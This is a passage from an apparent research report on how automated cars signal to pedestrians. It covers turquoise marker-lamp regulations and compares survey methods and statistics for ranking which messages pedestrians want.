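These studies were short, and most participants had little or no experience of automated cars. Learning that a car is driving itself is useful only to someone who knows how such cars behave. The effect could therefore grow in either direction as automated cars become common. People might wait more patiently for a car they trust to stop, or they might step out in front of it with less care.

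### Why the lamps are turquoise

Existing signals had left car designers few colours to use, as the AVIP team had found when it chose its light strip. Few people would associate turquoise, which engineers also call cyan or blue-green, with any of those signals. Yue and colleagues chose cyan for their projected paths because earlier research had found that it was easy to distinguish and did not suggest whether a vehicle would yield.

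They also cite research that found cyan intuitive for pedestrian crossings, so some people may take a marker lamp that only means "driving itself" as permission to cross. Designers have made this more likely by using cyan for other messages. The van in the German experiment pulsed cyan to show that it would yield, and PaveFlow used cyan for a path that pedestrians should keep clear of. Someone who had learned one of these meanings could misread the others.

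Keeping marker lamps steady would reduce the confusion, since a pulsing light could then mean something else. The US government has proposed allowing only steady lamps, but a UN task force was still asking in 2026 whether to permit pulsing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status Report*.

A marker lamp can hide a turn signal beside it, so ADAC wants enough distance between the two. The Japanese proposal would let them share a position, provided the marker lamp goes out on the side where the turn signal is flashing. Giving the turn signal priority seems right, because a pedestrian near a turning car needs to know its direction more urgently than whether it is driving itself.

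The US and UN drafts are similar in most respects:

| | US proposal, October 2026 | UN drafts, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One or two lamps at the front, at the rear and on each side | Front and rear, with side lamps depending on the vehicle |
| Minimum height | 15 inches (38 cm) | 25 cm |
| When lit | Only while the car drives itself and nobody has to watch the road | Automatically, while the car drives itself |
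| Brightness | Not covered in press accounts | Separate ranges for day and night |

Under the UN technical specifications summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a front lamp would have an intensity of 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 by night. The lower night range should reduce glare. People in China have complained that existing turquoise lamps are too bright, and that some are at eye level and distract drivers.

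### Where the rules stand in late 2026

No country has yet adopted a general rule that every automated car must carry a turquoise lamp. The documents that bear on the question have very different legal force:

| Document | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3134 | Recommended | Gives guidelines for marker lamps |
| ISO/PAS 23735:2025 | Recommended | Gives guidance on external visual messages |
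| UN regulation on marker lamps | Draft | Would set uniform rules for lamps and their installation |
| Singapore's 2024 rules | Binding | Provide for a distinctive light on automated vehicles |
| China's GB 4785 | Binding | Allows only white, yellow, amber and red exterior lights |
| China's marker-lamp standard | Draft | Would specify marker lamps |
| US standard FMVSS 108 | Binding | Restricts lamp colours, positions and patterns |
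| October 2026 change to FMVSS 108 | Draft | Would allow optional cyan marker lamps |

The engineering body SAE International first issued J3134 in 2019. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), covers the lamps' performance, installation and switching. Following it is voluntary and does not make a lamp legal.

The ISO document is also voluntary. BSI's *Road vehicles ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles*, on the same subject, covers only vehicles built to drive themselves at all times, and assumes that their design will set them apart from other vehicles. It therefore leaves out cars that switch between a human driver and an automated system, for which a mode lamp would be most informative.

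At the UN, the 2022 recommendations advised against requiring new signals on automated vehicles but proposed uniform rules for a lamp showing automated mode, for countries that wanted one. OICA objected to leaving each country to require, allow or forbid it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) reports that by October 2025, France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association supported lamps visible from every side, for pedestrians as well as the police. The task force planned to finish its draft in September 2026 for the working party's October session. One unresolved point was whether the lamps conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic.

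Singapore's position is less clear than it appears in the table. Tran and colleagues list its rules as requiring a distinctive light, but elsewhere they write that the authorities can impose such a requirement on trials. Either way, Singapore was the only country in their collection with an enacted rule of this kind.

China has moved in the opposite direction in practice. Li Auto began fitting turquoise lamps in 2022, and most Chinese brands followed. According to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026), the industry ministry has now ordered carmakers to stop, because GB 4785 does not allow the colour. Turquoise was missing from the list of permitted colours because no existing signal used it, which is also why designers chose it. The ministry has not yet decided what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars that already have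 the lamps.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already announced in its plan that it would amend FMVSS 108 for automated vehicles without manual controls. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the resulting proposal would let manufacturers fit four to eight cyan lamps that all switch on and off together. The lamps would be optional. Comments were due by 25 November 2026, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*.

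Mercedes-Benz has so far relied on permission from particular places to use turquoise lamps. It tested them in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, and Interia Motoryzacja's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie* reports that Mercedes-Benz was the first company approved to test them in Germany. These approvals cover only Mercedes-Benz and don't require other manufacturers to use the lamps.

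National differences could persist even if the UN adopts its regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps*, the task force's chair has proposed letting countries ban the lamps and requiring cars to keep them off where they are banned. Pedestrians could then identify an automated car by its lamps in some countries but not in others.

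## How preferences between messages are measured

Researchers ask pedestrians in several ways which messages matter most to them, and the method affects the answer. The same people can favour awareness under one method and intention under another without anyone changing their mind.

### Importance ratings

The simplest method is to ask how important each message is. Each person gives every message a score, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the scores. Merat, Louw and colleagues (2018), in *What externally presented information do VRUs require*, used this method in their survey about the CityMobil2 shuttles, where five kinds of information all averaged between 3.6 and 4.0 out of 5. (VRUs are vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.)

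Ratings can show how much people want each message, not just which ones they prefer. If every message averaged only 1.5, a designer could reasonably leave the display off the car. People can also rate two messages as equally important, which most other methods don't allow.

On a rating scale, a person can give every message a 5. People also use scales differently, so a cautious person's 3 may mean the same as an enthusiast's 5. Averaging the ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though people may not have meant them to be equal.

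People can rate two messages about equally and still clearly prefer one when asked to rank them. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people wearing augmented-reality (AR) glasses might communicate with automated vehicles. In its survey, 124 people rated five voice commands for a car and then ranked them. "Slow down" averaged 5.27 out of 7 and "Stop" averaged 5.20, with no significant difference, but 67.7% of participants ranked "Stop" first and only 10.5% ranked "Slow down" first.

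The two results are compatible. Someone who rates both commands a 6 still has to put one first in the ranking, and a slight preference shared by most people can produce a large majority. The questions also differed a little, since participants rated how applicable each command was but ranked the commands by preference. Across all five commands, a typical participant's ratings and ranking agreed fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.72. So ratings can separate good options from poor ones, but they are less useful for choosing between two good ones.

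### Full ranking

In a full ranking, each person orders all the items from most preferred, ranked 1, to least preferred. The researcher then calculates each item's mean rank, which is its average position. Cumbal and colleagues used this method for the four message types in the Uppsala survey.

Suppose 11 people rank the four types as follows. The numbers are invented.

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
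|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Awareness | Intention | Indication | State |
| 3 | Intention | Indication | Awareness | State |
| 2 | Intention | Indication | State | Awareness |

Awareness has a mean rank of (6 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 11, or 2.09. The same calculation for all four gives:

| Type | First places | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 6 | 2.09 |
| Intention | 5 | 1.55 |
| Indication | 0 | 2.55 |
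| State | 0 | 3.82 |

Awareness has the most first places. It also wins every head-to-head comparison, since 6 of the 11 people put it above intention, 6 above indication and 9 above state. But intention has a clearly better mean rank, because nobody placed it below second, while 5 people placed awareness third or fourth.

Whether awareness or intention ranks first depends on what the designer needs to decide. If the car can show only one message, awareness is the first choice of a narrow majority, while intention is a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes. If the car can show two, the designer can include both without ranking them. Researchers should choose the rule for ranking messages before seeing the data, because otherwise they could easily pick the rule that gives the answer they prefer.

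An item's mean rank also depends on what else is on the list, because it is 1 plus the average number of items that people placed above it. If the survey had offered only awareness and intention, and everyone had kept the same preferences, awareness would lead with a mean rank of 1.45 to intention's 1.55. The list of four types leaves out advice, and adding it could reverse the order of two other types even if nobody changed their mind about either.

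A mean rank can also hide disagreement. In the example, awareness has a mean rank close to 2, but nobody ranked it second. Six people thought it was the most useful message and the other five saw little point in it, which a designer would probably want to know. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing how many people gave each message each rank.

Finally, a ranking doesn't measure how much more a person values one message than another. Someone who badly wants awareness and intention but doesn't care about the rest can give the same ranking as someone who finds all four messages about equally useful.

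### Agreement and chance

Kendall's W measures how far people agree on an order. For *k* items, it is:

W = 12 Σ(mean rank − (k + 1)/2)² / (k(k² − 1))

The term (k + 1)/2 is the middle rank, 2.5 for four items, and every item would have this mean rank if people's preferences cancelled out. The formula squares each mean rank's distance from the middle, adds the squares and scales the total so that W runs from 0 (no overall order) to 1 (everyone gives the same order). In the example, the squares add up to 2.818, so W is 12 × 2.818 / 60, or 0.564. If people can give tied ranks, the denominator needs a correction, which the statistics package SimFIT includes.

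The Friedman test shows whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Its statistic for *n* people is *n*(*k* − 1)*W*. In the example, this is 11 × 3 × 0.564, or 18.6. If all 11 people had ranked at random, a value this large would occur in only about one in 3,000 surveys.

Most of that result comes from people's dislike of state, so it supports intention less strongly than it appears to. If we remove state and keep everyone's order for the other three types, W falls to 0.26 and the statistic to 5.6. Random rankings would produce a statistic at least that large about 6% of the time, just short of the usual standard for significance. A significant Friedman test shows only that some items differ. Researchers have to compare the items in pairs to find out which ones, and the 11 people split 6 to 5 between awareness and intention, the closest split possible.

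Significance is also a poor measure of agreement when the sample is large. Clérigo's 124 participants rated six AR designs for clarity, and the ratings differed between designs far more than chance would explain (Friedman test), but W was only 0.12. The average correlation between two participants' rankings was therefore also about 0.12, so one person's favourites would hardly help to predict another's. With 11 participants, the same W would not have been significant.

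### Why tests for separate groups don't fit

The Kruskal-Wallis test resembles the Friedman test but is meant for groups made up of different people. StatsRef's *Friedman ANOVA test* explains that the Friedman test ranks the values within each row (here, each person's answers), while Kruskal-Wallis ranks them across the whole data set. In the example, Kruskal-Wallis would treat the 44 ranks as coming from 44 people, with 11 judging awareness, another 11 judging intention, and so on.

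The ranks came from 11 people, and each person's four ranks always add up to 10, so anyone who ranks awareness higher has to rank something else lower. Chance differences between the mean ranks are therefore larger than they would be with separate groups, and a test that doesn't account for this will count some of that chance variation as a real difference.

For full rankings without ties, the Kruskal-Wallis statistic is (nk − 1)W, while the Friedman statistic is n(k − 1)W. In the example, the Kruskal-Wallis statistic would be 24.2 instead of 18.6. With four items and a large sample, the Kruskal-Wallis statistic is about a third too large, so a researcher who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm actually runs a risk of about 12%.

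The same problem affects comparisons between two items. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test compares separate groups, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two answers from the same person. Clérigo and colleagues used the Friedman and signed-rank tests, which suit their data. Cumbal and colleagues, however, used Kruskal-Wallis and rank-sum tests on rankings by the same people.

With importance ratings, the mistake usually has the opposite effect. People who rate one message highly tend to rate the others highly too. A test for separate groups treats these differences between people as noise, so it may miss a real difference between messages.

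### Paired comparison

In a paired comparison, a person sees two items at a time and picks one. Four items make six pairs, and *k* items make k(k − 1)/2. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that people find comparing pairs easier than ranking a list. Paired comparison can also separate items that people would put in the same category on a rating scale.

Asking people to choose between two messages at a time can show inconsistent preferences, which a ranking can't. For example, someone may choose awareness over intention, intention over indication, and then indication over awareness. If this happens often, people probably don't have a settled order, and a ranking question would have forced them to make one up.

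Researchers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item *i* a positive number π_i, called its worth, and the probability that a person chooses *i* over *j* is:

P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

An item with a worth of 3 would beat an item with a worth of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Software finds the worths that best fit the observed choices. Only their ratios matter, since multiplying all the worths by ten would not change any probability.

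The model simplifies by giving each item one worth for everybody. Suppose the 11 people in the example compared every pair and chose according to their rankings. Intention would win 27 of its 33 comparisons and awareness 21. When everyone judges every pair, the model orders items by their total wins, so intention would come first. The model would also predict that intention beats awareness 68% of the time, although awareness would win that comparison 6 to 5. A single worth can't describe a message that narrowly beats its main rival but often loses to weaker ones. The basic model also treats all the choices as independent, even though one person's choices are related. Cattelan reviews more realistic models that allow for this but are harder to fit.

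*Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) used paired comparison to find out which signals suit which messages. Twenty people at the University of Leeds wore a virtual-reality headset and read one of three messages: "I am giving way", "I am in automated mode" or "I will start moving". They then saw two cars side by side, each with a different signal, and chose the one that better conveyed the message. There were ten signals, including pulsing light bands, single lamps, beeps and flashing headlights, so each message needed 45 comparisons, for a total of 135.

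Flashing headlights ranked first for giving way, although they were not significantly better than a fast-pulsing light band, with or without beeps. A slow-pulsing band ranked first for automated mode. The fast-pulsing band with beeps was well ahead for "I will start moving", and was significantly better than every other signal except the same band without beeps.

Worths are relative to the other signals on offer, so the best signal for a message might still convey it badly. The Leeds team checked this by having the same people rate, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that each signal conveyed each message. These are the average ratings for four of the ten signals:

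| Signal | "I am giving way" | "I am in automated mode" | "I will start moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-pulsing band | 4.58 | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Fast-pulsing band with beeps | 4.57 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
| Flashing headlights | 4.18 | 1.82 | 3.39 |
| Slow-pulsing band | 3.93 | 5.33 | 3.33 |

The fast-pulsing band conveyed all three messages about equally well. That is worrying, because a pedestrian can cross when a car is giving way but should wait when it is about to start. The Leeds researchers suggest that people took fast pulsing as a general sign that the car was about to change its behaviour. Testing only the giving-way message would have made the band look like an excellent way to convey it.

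The figures are imprecise because a technical error lost some of the answers, leaving 8 to 20 for each comparison and 11 to 18 for each rating. The signals also appeared without any traffic situation, and a car's motion might have made their meaning clearer.

This study compared signals for a given message but did not ask people which message they wanted. Researchers do not seem to have compared the four message types with each other in this way. The experiment would be easy, with only six questions per person, one for each pair of types.

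### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) also uses pairs, but people say how much more important one item is than the other. The usual scale runs from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for an extreme difference. The researcher enters the answers in a judgement matrix, where each cell shows how many times as important the row item is as the column item. Suppose one person compares three message types:

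| | Awareness | Intention | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awareness** | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| **Intention** | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **State** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

To turn the matrix into weights, the researcher can divide each column by its total and then average across each row. This gives 0.3 for awareness, 0.6 for intention and 0.1 for state. Formally, the weights are the eigenvector for the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λmax, but the averaging method gives exactly the same result for a matrix as consistent as this one.

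These answers fit together perfectly, because intention is twice as important as awareness, awareness is three times as important as state, and intention is six times as important as state. For consistent answers, λmax equals the number of items, *n*, and contradictions make it larger. The consistency index measures the excess:

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

The consistency ratio is this index divided by its average for matrices filled in at random. Researchers normally accept a ratio below 0.1. If the same person had said that state was three times as important as awareness, λmax would rise from 3 to 3.56 and the ratio to about 0.5, so the researcher would have to ask again or discard the answers. The check detects careless answers, but someone who misunderstood "state" to mean the car's speed could still pass it easily.

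*External Human-Machine Interface Design for Automated Vehicles Based on Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Yang and OuYang, 2022) applied the method to an eHMI. Fifty people, including interface designers and researchers, compared six features of a design and then the options within each feature.

| Feature | Weight | Preferred option | Option's weight within the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.452 | Radiator grille | 0.503 |
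| Technology | 0.246 | Display | 0.633 |
| Colour | 0.144 | Traffic colours | 0.647 |
| Graphics | 0.083 | Pedestrian symbol | 0.471 |
| Text | 0.047 | "Please passing" | 0.416 |
| Human-like features | 0.027 | Smile | 0.496 |

Multiplying the two weights gives an option's overall importance. The radiator grille scores 0.227 and "Please passing" 0.020, so the display's position appears to matter about 11 times as much as the best wording. All the matrices passed the consistency check, with ratios between 0.013 and 0.081.

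These weights are for design features, not for the four message types. Graphics can convey the same content as text, and a well-placed display is useless if it shows nothing, so the low weight for text doesn't mean that people care little about what a car tells them. The study's closest comparison of message types was among its four texts. Two gave advice ("Please passing" and "No passing") and together received 0.728 of the weight within text, while "About to start", an intention message, received 0.157. The fourth was "Thanks". None conveyed awareness or told pedestrians that the car would yield.

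Yang and OuYang also don't explain how they combined 50 people's judgements into one matrix. Researchers commonly use the geometric mean, which can hide disagreement. If half the group thought awareness nine times as important as intention and the other half thought the reverse, the geometric mean would be 1, meaning equal importance, and the result would look perfectly consistent. The same 50 people later judged the finished design favourably, but it followed their own stated preferences and wasn't compared with another design.

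### Best-worst choice

Best-worst choice, which market researchers call MaxDiff, suits longer lists. A person sees a few items at a time and picks the most and least important, then repeats this with other sets until every item has appeared several times. A simple score for an item is the number of times people picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important.

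Choosing the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the order of the middle two unknown. This saves little effort for the four message types, which people can rank directly. It would save more for a longer list, such as the eight message categories that Dey and colleagues found among existing designs, which would need 28 paired comparisons.

In the 11-person example, awareness would be best six times and worst twice, for a score of 4. Intention would be best five times and never worst, for a score of 5, so intention would win.

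*UXR Point of View on Product Feature Prioritization* (2025) describes a simpler version in which people choose only the best item. The usual layout is a grid with two questions about each item, which is hard to use with a screen reader and takes long enough to tire people out. The best-only version is an ordinary multiple-choice question. Accessibility matters here because blind pedestrians have a particular interest in the result. But the best-only version doesn't show what people like least. In the example, awareness would win under this version by 6 to 5.

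Researchers do not seem to have used best-worst choice on eHMI message types so far.

### Problems that all the methods share

The results of every method depend on how the researcher words the options. In the study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, people found texts about slowing down less clear than texts about stopping, so a survey that described an intention message as "it shows that it is slowing down" would probably make intention messages seem less useful than they are.

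Rankings also depend on how many messages respondents can choose and which ones they are offered. Kim and Park (2025), in *Analysis of User Acceptance and Perception for External HMIs*, asked 900 South Korean drivers which messages on the front of an automated car would help them as pedestrians at a crosswalk. When respondents could choose up to three, messages about the car's driving intention led with 69.8% according to the results table, though the article's text puts "Pedestrian Detected" first with 68.7%. When they could choose only one, "Pedestrian Detected" led with 41.0%, ahead of "Please Go Ahead" with 24.4%. A message can do well in a top-three question because it is many people's second choice, as intention is in the 11-person example, but differences in the options offered may also explain the change.

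Example pictures cause a similar problem. The pictures in the Uppsala survey may have helped people understand abstract terms, but they also gave them something else to judge. Two of the AR designs in Clérigo's survey showed a traffic light without a pedestrian symbol, and 18 participants asked for pedestrian lights instead. Eight pointed out that a projected crosswalk could mislead people if it didn't line up with the direction they were walking. A low score for these designs might reflect the drawing rather than the idea. Showing different people different examples of the same message type would help to separate the two.

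Layout can also influence answers. According to *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, some people rank items in a geometric pattern on the page, such as straight down the list, whatever their preferences. If the list always begins with awareness, these people will make it look more preferred than it is. Researchers can shuffle the order for each person to spread the effect evenly, but these answers will still pull every mean rank towards the middle. If a fifth of respondents answered this way, an item with a true mean rank of 1.55 would appear to have a mean rank of 1.74. A ranking question with a known correct answer can help estimate how many people are not answering seriously. Careful participants can also make mistakes. Clérigo and colleagues reused numbered labels in a different order when they asked people to match gestures to voice commands, and at least one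 person seems to have chosen a gesture by its old number.

People in these studies also have to imagine the encounter. They sit at a screen with unlimited time and often know what each message is supposed to mean, whereas a pedestrian at a real kerb may have two seconds to interpret an unfamiliar light. Merat and colleagues point out that people's opinion of a system before they use it may not match their acceptance of it afterwards, so they questioned people who had already ridden in the shuttles. This is better than asking complete novices, but riding in a shuttle is different from crossing the road in front of one.

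The hardest problem to avoid is that people answering a questionnaire can ask for more messages without facing the drawbacks. Every extra message on a real car takes time to read and competes with the others for attention, but a respondent can rate them all as very important. Ranking, paired comparison, AHP and best-worst choice make people choose between messages, but don't let them choose no message. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical preferences although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Adding "no message" to the list would fix this, because people would rank any message they would rather not see below it.

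Researchers could also state in the question how much a longer message delays pedestrians. Bazilinskyy's estimate of how text length slows responses implies that adding "I see you" to a display that already shows "Stopping" would slow them by roughly half a second, during which a car moving at 10 m/s travels about 5 m. A survey could ask people whether they would still want to know that the car had detected them if it meant understanding half a second later that it was going to stop.

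## How pedestrians rank the four types

In surveys about what an automated vehicle should tell them, pedestrians usually rank awareness and intention close together at the top and the vehicle's speed last. The surveys differ on which of the top two comes first and on where turn signals and automated mode rank.

### The Uppsala survey

Cumbal and colleagues recruited people living in Europe through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The team combined the rankings from its pilot and main studies, and reports 76 participants from 14 countries (38 women, 37 men and one non-binary person), with an average age of 31. Only 22 were sure they had ever seen an automated vehicle, and only 6 were sure they had interacted with one.

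Participants read a short introduction to automated vehicles and looked at a collage of displays from earlier research. The researchers then introduced the four types of information, and participants ranked them by preference. Participants had not yet seen any particular crossing, so they had to rank the types for traffic in general or imagine a situation.

| Type | Mean rank (1 is best) | Standard deviation |
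|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Intention | 1.93 | 0.78 |
| Indication | 2.69 | 1.04 |
| State | 3.45 | 0.85 |

Awareness ranks ahead of intention by a hundredth of a place on average, or about one place in total across the whole sample. If one person who ranked awareness just above intention had swapped them, intention would have come first. The standard deviations, which measure how far people's answers spread around the mean, differ more than the averages do, because people disagreed more about awareness than about intention.

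### Re-checking the statistics

Cumbal and colleagues used tests meant for separate groups, but the Friedman test can be calculated from their published means. For 76 complete rankings, the Friedman statistic is about 73. If everyone had ranked at random, a value above 16 would occur in only one survey in a thousand. Kendall's W is about 0.32, which indicates moderate agreement on the order.

The means also imply a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of about 97 for 76 complete rankings. Rounding of the means could shift this by only about 1.5, but the printed value is 84.8. The same calculation for the survey's other ranking, of seven ways to present information, gives about 52, close to the printed 53.0. A value of 84.8 would fit about 66 or 67 complete rankings, so some people may not have finished the question, or one of the printed numbers may be wrong; the published results don't show which. This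 makes little difference to the conclusion, because even with 66 people the Friedman statistic would be about 63.

Most of the differences between pairs of types are also larger than chance alone would likely produce. The standard deviation of the gap between two ranks can't be larger than the sum of their separate standard deviations. For intention and indication this limit is 1.82, so the standard error for 76 people is at most 0.21. The average gap is 0.76, more than three times as large. By the same calculation, awareness ranks ahead of indication, and indication ahead of state, by at least three standard errors.

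The gap of 0.01 between awareness and intention is no evidence that pedestrians rank one above the other. The layout of the question could also have affected their order. Cumbal and colleagues list the four types in the order in which they finished, and do not mention shuffling the list for each participant. Suppose participants saw the list in this order and a fifth of them ranked straight down it. Everyone else's mean ranks would then be 1.91 for intention, 2.15 for awareness, 2.61 for indication and 3.31 for state, which would put intention ahead of awareness but leave indication third and state fourth.

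### Why awareness divided people

The ranks for awareness are more spread out than those for intention, which the mean ranks alone do not show. About 54% of people ranked awareness first or fourth, compared with about 34% for intention. These shares can be calculated from the mean and standard deviation of each type's ranks. If *r* is the rank someone gives a type, then (*r* − 2)(*r* − 3) equals 2 when the rank is first or fourth, and 0 when it is second or third, so half the average of this product is the share of people who ranked the type first or fourth.

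The same figures imply that between about 38% and 54% of people ranked awareness first, and between about 25% and 34% ranked intention first. So awareness was the more common first choice, but enough people ranked it low to cancel out that advantage, much as in the invented group of 11 people in the previous section.

The published results don't show why people disagreed. Some may have ranked detection first because yielding depends on it, while others may have thought it redundant once a car shows it will stop.

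After the ranking, participants drew their own displays for two crossings. The first was a zebra crossing with a traffic light. The second had no clear signals, more people, including children, and a car so close that only its windscreen was available for the display. In the first set of drawings, text mostly confirmed that the car had detected a pedestrian or gave a clear instruction. The ranking question had left out advice, but participants asked for it when they could draw freely. Some suggested that a car could address several pedestrians at once by using arrows, bars or icons to show where it had detected people. One researcher interpreted all the drawings, so they are weaker evidence than the rankings.

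### People who had used driverless shuttles

Merat and colleagues surveyed people with more experience. Between November 2014 and February 2016, the CityMobil2 project ran small driverless shuttles in La Rochelle in France, Lausanne in Switzerland and Trikala in Greece. The survey covered 664 pedestrians and cyclists who had shared space with a shuttle and ridden in one at least once.

Participants looked at two photographs of a shuttle near pedestrians. One showed a marked lane for the shuttle, and the other showed a space that everyone shared. For each photograph, they rated the importance of five messages on a scale from 1 to 5.

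| What the shuttle would tell people | Shared space | Marked lane |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Whether it is going to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 |

In these averages, stopping ranks slightly above detection in both settings, and turning ranks above it in shared space, although detection is the most important message according to the abstract. The gaps are tiny except for speed, which is clearly separate from the rest, perhaps because the shuttles moved at about 10 km/h and anyone could see they were slow.

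Differences between the cities may explain why the abstract favours detection. People in La Rochelle considered detection and turning the most important messages. Those in Lausanne thought everything except speed was important, and those in Trikala showed no significant preference. Trikala supplied 315 of the 664 participants, so its answers weigh heavily in a simple average. Weighting each city equally would give La Rochelle's preference for detection more influence.

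People were significantly more interested in knowing whether the shuttle was stopping or turning when there was no marked lane. Lane markings made no significant difference to the scores for detection, speed or starting. Without a lane, the shuttle could go in any direction, so pedestrians had more reason to ask about turning. Most participants also believed that they had priority over the shuttle in shared space, which gave them a particular reason to ask whether it would stop.

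The markings had no such effect in Trikala, where people also wanted to know the shuttle's speed more than those in the other cities did. The Trikala shuttle ran through the city centre in a former bus lane, with several junctions and ordinary traffic nearby. Merat and colleagues suggest that people there may have wanted as much information as possible in a complicated setting, or that attitudes to traffic rules differ between northern and southern Europe. The survey can't separate these explanations, because the routes and the mix of participants also differed between cities. More than half of the Lausanne participants were between 18 and 24, compared with 13% in Trikala.

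The survey team did not ask about automated mode because, as Schieben and colleagues explain, anyone could see that the shuttles had no driver. The team did not ask about advice either. Speed was the only state message on the list, so its low score doesn't show that people would be indifferent to a lamp showing that an ordinary-looking car is in automated mode.

### China, Germany and the United States

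A more recent survey included both speed and automated mode. In the doctoral dissertation *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* (Delft University of Technology), Wesseling (2025) analysed answers from 251 people in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States. Respondents watched videos of seven ways for a car to communicate, from a display on the front to augmented reality, and then rated 12 possible messages.

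| Message | Type, as defined here | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| It is giving right of way | Intention | 4.12 |
| It has detected you | Awareness | 4.09 |
| It is turning | Intention or indication | 3.98 |
| It will change direction | Intention or indication | 3.97 |
| It is performing a special manoeuvre, such as parking | Intention | 3.94 |
| It is driving autonomously | State | 3.94 |
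| Why it is behaving as it does | None of the four | 3.88 |
| What its trajectory is | Intention | 3.87 |
| It is slowing down | State or intention | 3.86 |
| It is going to start moving | Intention | 3.83 |
| It is taking right of way | Intention | 3.82 |
| Its speed | State | 3.79 |

The top two scores did not differ significantly. Wesseling counts giving right of way as awareness, so awareness ranks both first and second in the dissertation. Under this report's definitions, giving way is an intention, so the result is another tie between awareness and intention.

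State messages do better in this survey than in Uppsala's. Speed ranks last again, but a message that the vehicle is in automated mode scores slightly higher than one that it is slowing down or starting to move. People who saw only the word "state" could not have expressed this difference.

The scale makes small differences hard to interpret. A 5 meant "I like it that way", a 4 meant "it must be that way" and a 3 meant neutral. Someone who considered detection essential would therefore give it a lower score than someone who thought it a pleasant extra. All 12 averages fell within a third of a point, so this scoring could easily have changed the order.

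The average score across all messages was 4.32 in China, 3.89 in the United States and 3.55 in Germany. Wesseling suggests that Chinese participants may want more information. But they also gave the highest average ratings for trust and usability, so they may have used the upper end of the scale more. Comparing the order of messages within each country avoids this problem. Giving way and detection stood out most clearly in Germany, less in China and least in the United States. Speed was among the highest-rated messages in China, but Germans and Americans rated it well below the others.

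Participants also chose between a car that describes itself ("I brake, I see you") and one that gives advice ("You can cross"). About 61% preferred the description, with similar majorities in all three countries. The dissertation calls this perspective "egocentric", which usually means the opposite in this literature, and its summary says the preferred messages were worded from the road user's point of view. But it is clear from the question that the majority chose messages about the vehicle. They preferred these even though, in the tests of wording and icons, people found advice clearer and responded to it faster.

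### Deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

Deaf people can't hear an approaching car or a spoken message, so they might need different information. In the focus groups for *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), 12 people watched videos of six designs and ranked them. Six participants were deaf or hard of hearing, and the other six were specialists, including accessibility researchers and an interface designer.

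The two designs described earlier came first, the cyan light bar with a mean rank of 2.25 and the text display with 2.50. A pedestrian symbol that appeared when the car was going to yield followed at 2.58. A projection on the road averaged 3.42 and a smile 4.75. The design closest to an awareness message came last, at 5.50. It was a small cyan square at the bottom of the windscreen that pointed at the pedestrian and followed them across the road. The standard deviation of its ranks was only 0.52, so all 12 people must have put it fifth or sixth.

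Agreement was stronger than in the Uppsala survey, with a Kendall's W of 0.51. But people were ranking designs, and the small moving square was hard to understand. It scored 1.90 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.40 for the text, and 15.9 on a 21-point scale of mental effort, compared with 7.0 for the light bar. The square also meant that the car intended to yield, so it was not a pure awareness message. The result is therefore good evidence against this design, but much weaker evidence that deaf people don't care whether a car has detected them.

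The team then dropped the tracking square and used the best three designs in the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, in which half of the participants were deaf or hard of hearing. A light strip with text and a light strip with a symbol tied for first place, each with a mean rank of 1.66. The light strip alone averaged 2.81 and no display 3.88. All the displays conveyed the same information, so this ranking compares only ways of showing it. Still, some participants found the light reassuring because they took it to mean that the car had seen them, although it was not designed to convey that.

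Participants rated how necessary visual and spoken messages were on a scale from 1 to 7. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people averaged 6.44 for visual messages and 4.31 for speech, while hearing people averaged 5.88 and 5.06. The differences between the groups were not significant, but only 9 of the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants could hear the spoken messages.

Opinions on advice were mixed. The focus groups wanted pedestrians to decide for themselves. In the later study, one deaf or hard-of-hearing participant complained that lights alone show what the car is doing but not what she should do. The symbol that tied for first place also comes close to advice. It showed a standing figure while the car slowed and a walking figure once it had stopped, and several people compared it to a traffic sign.

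### What people ask for in their own words

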